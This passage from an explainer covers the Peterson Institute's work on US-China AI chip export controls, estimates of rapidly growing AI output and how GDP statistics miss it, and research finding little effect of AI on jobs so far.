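Many people in Washington think AI chips should never be part of a trade deal. When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, the former Commerce Department official Eric Hirschhorn called it "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade" (ARY News, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*). Bown has accepted part of this argument. In his 2020 paper *Export Controls*, he wrote that controls can be the best available policy when an export is itself a genuine security threat, but that governments can also misuse them to take income from other countries.

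Critical minerals are also a security matter because weapons need them, so exchanging chips for minerals isn't like exchanging chips for soybean sales. But the United States can reduce its exposure to a mineral cutoff without making China less safe, whereas a lead in AI computing is valuable only while the other side is behind. Keynes was initially drawn to the case against chip controls, but she told The Wire China that this "zero-sum element" helped persuade her to favour them on balance.

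Negotiators could leave advanced AI chips out of the talks and bargain over equipment for making older ones. But Chinese firms are already investing heavily in older chips, so the concession might not be worth much to Beijing. American officials are least willing to give up the technology China needs most.

Governments have already mixed export controls with trade negotiations. The Center for a New American Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) describes the controls as a key sticking point in that summer's trade talks. At their May 2026 summit, by contrast, Trump and Xi agreed to set up working groups on tariff cuts for "non-strategic" goods, according to Lincicome's *The 'No Headline' China-US Summit Was Very Revealing* (2026). Bown's proposal concerns strategic goods instead.

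### The push for strict enforcement in late 2026

Supporters of strict controls want to keep the gap in computing power as wide as possible. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April that selling China cutting-edge AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported. In Senate testimony in June, David Feith objected to the administration's loosening of the limits on the H20 and H200. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

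Their case became much stronger politically in November, when leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned, but Nvidia brought him back within weeks, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that senators from both parties also asked Huang about his relationship with President Trump at the Senate's December hearing on chip smuggling.

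In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) used the Megaspeed case to show how easily a company can get around rules that depend on where it is registered. Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and sellers needed no licence because on paper it was Singaporean. Huang testified that he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

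McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected Congress to pass stronger controls by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which make chips one step below the most advanced. Under these laws, the president would no longer control much of what Bown wants the two countries to negotiate over.

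Castro (2026) drew a different lesson from the scandal, arguing in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* for targeted enforcement because sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates the effects of two policy scenarios. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and ends H200 licences. The table gives the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of the total available to Chinese firms.

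| US policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger lead whether Chinese chip production is weak or strong. It also acts quickly, doubling the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12. But critics of the controls believe that strict enforcement would itself make China's chip industry succeed. If they are right, the fair comparison is between a transactional policy with weak Chinese production and a strict policy with strong production. Both give a gap of 5 times in 2030, though the strict policy would still have given the United States a larger lead in the years before. That earlier lead matters a great deal to those who expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon, and much less to those who expect gradual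 progress.

The transactional scenario doesn't test Bown's proposal, because renting out computing power keeps China dependent on the United States, while he wants both countries to become less dependent. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

### How much influence has the institute had?

The institute's scholars have good access to policymakers. Lovely testified to the USCC in 2024 on how to respond to China's nonmarket practices (*May 23 2024 Hearing Transcript*). Another witness on that panel, the trade lawyer Jamieson Greer, became US Trade Representative in 2025. Bown worked for President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers in 2010–11 and at the State Department from January 2024 to January 2025.

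This doesn't show whether their work changed any decisions. Bown was in government during the Biden administration's last rounds of chip controls, but the Commerce Department issued them, and his job title doesn't establish that he had a part in them. Lovely's appearance before the commission is some evidence of her standing, but not of her effect on policy. Stronger evidence would be an official crediting the institute's research for a decision, or a rule adopting one of its distinctive ideas. The remote-access rule and the bills before Congress look nothing like Bown's bargain.

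Press attention is easier to document. Bown and Keynes appeared on The Daily Show in May 2026, and Fortune suggested that their book might be the most useful thing to read about that month's summit. That summer, Bown also wrote about the trade war with Canada for The New York Times and Foreign Affairs. Much of this coverage was more about tariffs and supply chains than AI chips.

Chorzempa discussed the Nvidia affair in an interview published on the day of the Senate hearing. He said that the scrutiny had made tighter chip restrictions more likely and that the remote-access rule had closed off an option for Chinese firms that relied on Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). He thought the change could hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term. The article mentions neither the H200 nor Huang's testimony, and a search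 in early December found no statement from the institute's scholars on whether the H200 sales were a good idea.

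## What does the institute say about the economic effects of AI?

How much AI a country gets from its chips depends on the software running on them as well as their computing power, though debates about chip controls usually focus on computing power. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, an economist at the Bank of Canada, have tried to measure both computing power and software improvements for the United States. They found that AI production is growing enormously and that official statistics barely show it. Jed Kolko, a senior fellow at the institute, reviewed the research on AI and jobs and found no clear effect on the labour market so far. Both findings can be true because a country can produce far more AI before its businesses work out how to use it.

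In May 2026, the institute published Korinek and McKelvey's estimates in a working paper, *Measuring the AI economy*, and a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* The table gives the growth rates they estimated, which are the same for 2024 and 2025, and converts them into multiples.

| United States | Growth per year | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | over 140% | 2.4 |
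| Computing capacity | over 200% | 3 |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | over 2,000% | 21 |

Output here includes inference (running finished models to answer requests) and the training and research that go into new models. The quality adjustment makes output comparable over time. If a developer paid $10 last year for work that a model of the same standard now does for $1, $10 of spending now buys ten times as much output. Korinek and McKelvey base the adjustment on the prices AI companies charge developers for a fixed level of performance and on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result.

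### More data centres, better chips and better algorithms

AI output grew so quickly because three kinds of growth multiplied each other. Companies built more data centres, each dollar spent on chips bought more computing, and better algorithms got more out of each unit of computing. Korinek and McKelvey say that algorithms contributed the most. Their growth rates allow a rough split (the calculation is not theirs):

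2.4 (spending) × 1.25 (computing per dollar) × 7 (output per unit of computing) = 21

The 7 is the least certain of these numbers. The economist Timothy Taylor wrote in a discussion of the work on his blog, Conversable Economist, that the computing needed for a fixed level of AI has been falling by about two-thirds a year. That would explain a factor of 3. The rest presumably comes from the prices charged to developers, which can also fall because AI companies are competing harder and accepting smaller profits, so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may really be lower profits for those companies.

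If algorithms matter this much, Chinese companies that can copy or reinvent them will make a lot of progress even without better chips. But chips still matter, because a country with five times the computing power of another gets about five times the output from the same algorithms.

### Why falling prices hide the growth

GDP adds up what people pay for things, and the price of AI has been collapsing. If spending grows 2.4-fold while adjusted output grows 21-fold, the implied price of a fixed amount of output is (again, this is not Korinek and McKelvey's own calculation):

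2.4 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.11

That is a fall of about 89% in one year. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Korinek and McKelvey explain that AI revenues grow only moderately because the price of a given capability falls almost as fast as adjusted output rises. They compare AI to the semiconductor industry, which for decades produced vastly more computing power without becoming a large part of the economy. This "moderate" growth is still very fast by other standards, since spending more than doubles every year.

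AI is also hard to find in official statistics because they sort activity by industry. A data centre's building, chips and software fall under different headings. Korinek and McKelvey therefore propose "AI GDP", which treats the whole sector as one economic unit. They estimate it at about $250 billion in 2025 before any quality adjustment, which is less than 1% of America's GDP of around $30 trillion. With the adjustment, AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% a year according to the working paper, and roughly 2,600% according to the brief.

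### Is 21 times as much AI worth 21 times as much?

Taylor doubts it. Government statisticians have adjusted for quality for years. He gives the example of computers, whose official consumer price index fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. That was the fall in the price of a machine as good as a 2005 model, which few shoppers still wanted, and the amount they actually paid for a computer didn't fall by that much. He objects that this kind of adjustment tracks what producers make and doesn't directly measure how much buyers value the improvement. Extra speed and power may be very useful up to a point and much less useful after that.

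He seems clearly right that the 2,000% figure shouldn't be read as a gain in welfare. Compounded over two years, it implies a 441-fold increase in output, and it is hard to believe that Americans benefited 441 times as much from AI in 2025 as in 2023. But the figure can be a reasonable estimate of production, which is what Korinek and McKelvey set out to measure.

The distinction matters a great deal if anyone wants to add the adjusted figures to ordinary GDP. Suppose AI makes up 0.5% of an economy, consumers buy all of it, and nothing else grows. Valued at last year's prices, the extra AI makes the whole economy 10% bigger:

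(99.5 + 0.5 × 21) ÷ 100 = 1.10

The same extra AI makes the economy only about 1% bigger when valued at this year's much lower prices. The figure based on the old prices is too high, because people bought 21 times as much AI only after the price had dropped by 89%, and most of them wouldn't have paid the old price for all of it. The 1% figure is too low, because it values even the most useful AI at the new low price. Averaging the two, as American statisticians do, gives growth of around 5%, all from a sector that started at half a percent of the economy. But businesses use a lot of AI to make other things, and that AI adds to GDP only through what they sell.

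### A separate set of accounts

In their brief, Korinek and McKelvey urge statistical agencies to start building "satellite accounts" for AI now, before the lack of data causes problems for policy. These official tables supplement the main GDP figures by bringing together data on an activity that is normally spread across several industry categories, as existing satellite accounts do for tourism.

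Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, were already working on measuring AI's contribution to it. In April 2026, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak pointed out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that most research looks at how people use AI and little is known about its production. They want statistics on AI's contribution to growth, the industries that produce AI and the number of people those industries employ.

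Plain figures for spending and employment would be useful even if nobody ever agreed on the quality adjustment, but they wouldn't be simple to collect. A cloud company may run AI models and ordinary websites in the same building, and someone would have to decide how to divide the costs between them.

### Korinek's post at Anthropic

Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia, where he directs an initiative on the economics of transformative AI, according to UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek*. Brookings' *Anton Korinek* lists several other posts, including a consultancy for the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office.

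He also works for Anthropic, an AI company. In June 2025 he joined its ten-member Economic Advisory Council, as Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining its Economic Research team, on leave from the university, to lead a study of how AI could transform economic activity. The Peterson Institute published his estimates two months later. In June, the slides for his Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), listed the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations and stated that the views were his own and based on research at the university.

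Anthropic has something to gain when officials and investors see AI as a huge and fast-growing sector, so readers of the estimates should know about the job. But the job isn't a reason to reject the estimates, because the prices companies charge developers are public, the working paper has a technical appendix on its methods, and McKelvey works for a central bank.

### What has AI done to jobs?

Kolko reviewed the research and found the evidence inconclusive. He concluded that it was too early to say AI had harmed particular groups of workers. He presented the review on 10 March 2026 at an event that the institute held with the Budget Lab at Yale and Brookings' Hamilton Project, and Brookings published it as *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Kolko oversaw the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis as an under secretary of commerce from 2022 to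 2024. He now works for both the institute and the investment firm Rokos Capital Management.

Most of the studies rank occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how likely AI is to take over or help with the work, and then compare changes in employment between more and less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of young workers had fallen more in highly exposed occupations, with little difference among older workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a government household survey and found that unemployment had risen less for workers in exposed occupations.

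These results don't flatly contradict each other. As Kolko notes, the household survey is too small to reveal much about narrow age groups, so a real problem for 23-year-old programmers could be hidden in the average. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted in any occupation. The payroll study is better suited to finding harm to young workers, but it still has to show that AI caused that harm.

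Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and its timing better fits the rise in interest rates. Chatbots therefore didn't start the decline, though they could have made it worse later. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home, and either difference could explain some of the gap.

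Kolko is also wary of what companies say about themselves, because a chief executive sounds more impressive announcing that AI has made some staff unnecessary than admitting to having hired too many people in 2021.

At the March event, Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, called AI's total effect on the labour market "quite small" but was less sure about entry-level workers in exposed jobs, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026). Federal Reserve economists later came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which found small and mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. They had mostly finished their analysis by June. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

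### Why so much AI has changed so little so far

In a July interview, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), Kolko said that AI was easy to see in business investment, trade and share prices, which all reflect the money going into AI. Its effects on work depend on how companies use it, and the review cited a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than a fifth of firms were using AI. Although an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, a company may need years to redesign its operations around one, especially if the managers in charge could lose their own jobs.

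Korinek and McKelvey's measure also counts the training of new models as output in the year it takes place, before any customer has used them. So their 2,000% figure can't be used to forecast jobs. The quiet labour market of early 2026 can't be used that way either, as Kolko points out. He calls the early findings weak signals about the future, since AI keeps improving and any published study describes the AI of some months earlier.

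Most studies of single firms and teams report that AI made people more productive, often in coding or customer service, though Kolko mentions one in which it slowed developers down and another in which consultants relied on it for tasks it couldn't do. He warns that the firms in these studies adopted AI early and may not be typical.

He also thinks economists have paid too little attention to how AI might change people's willingness to work. More people might want jobs if AI took over household chores, and fewer might if it made leisure more enjoyable. He cites the contraceptive pill as a precedent, because it transformed women's education and careers even though few economists would name it as a labour-market technology.

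If AI starts to displace many workers, Kolko expects past upheavals to offer some guidance on the transition. Competition from Chinese imports hit particular towns very hard, and studies of earlier regional shocks found that local employment never fully recovered. Clerical jobs are among the most exposed to AI but are spread fairly evenly around the country, so people who lose them may find other work nearby, provided AI has not also stopped other local employers from hiring.

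The speakers at the institute's event differed in what they expected from AI. Peter Orszag, who runs the investment bank Lazard, bet that AI would increasingly affect the labour market over the next five years and that people who think it can't contribute to judgement would be proved wrong. Kolko said in July that humans may always be better at some forms of judgement and creativity. But he also said that it is incredibly hard to predict what AI will be able to do even six or twelve months ahead, so he had little basis for saying "always".

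Karen Dynan, who presented the institute's economic outlook in spring 2026, has examined how governments could respond to AI while its economic effects are still disputed. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a July paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner work through long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for the owners of capital. For each scenario, they consider the effect on federal debt and possible changes to taxes, support for laid-off workers and the ownership of capital. They see particular value in policies that would work well in several of the scenarios.
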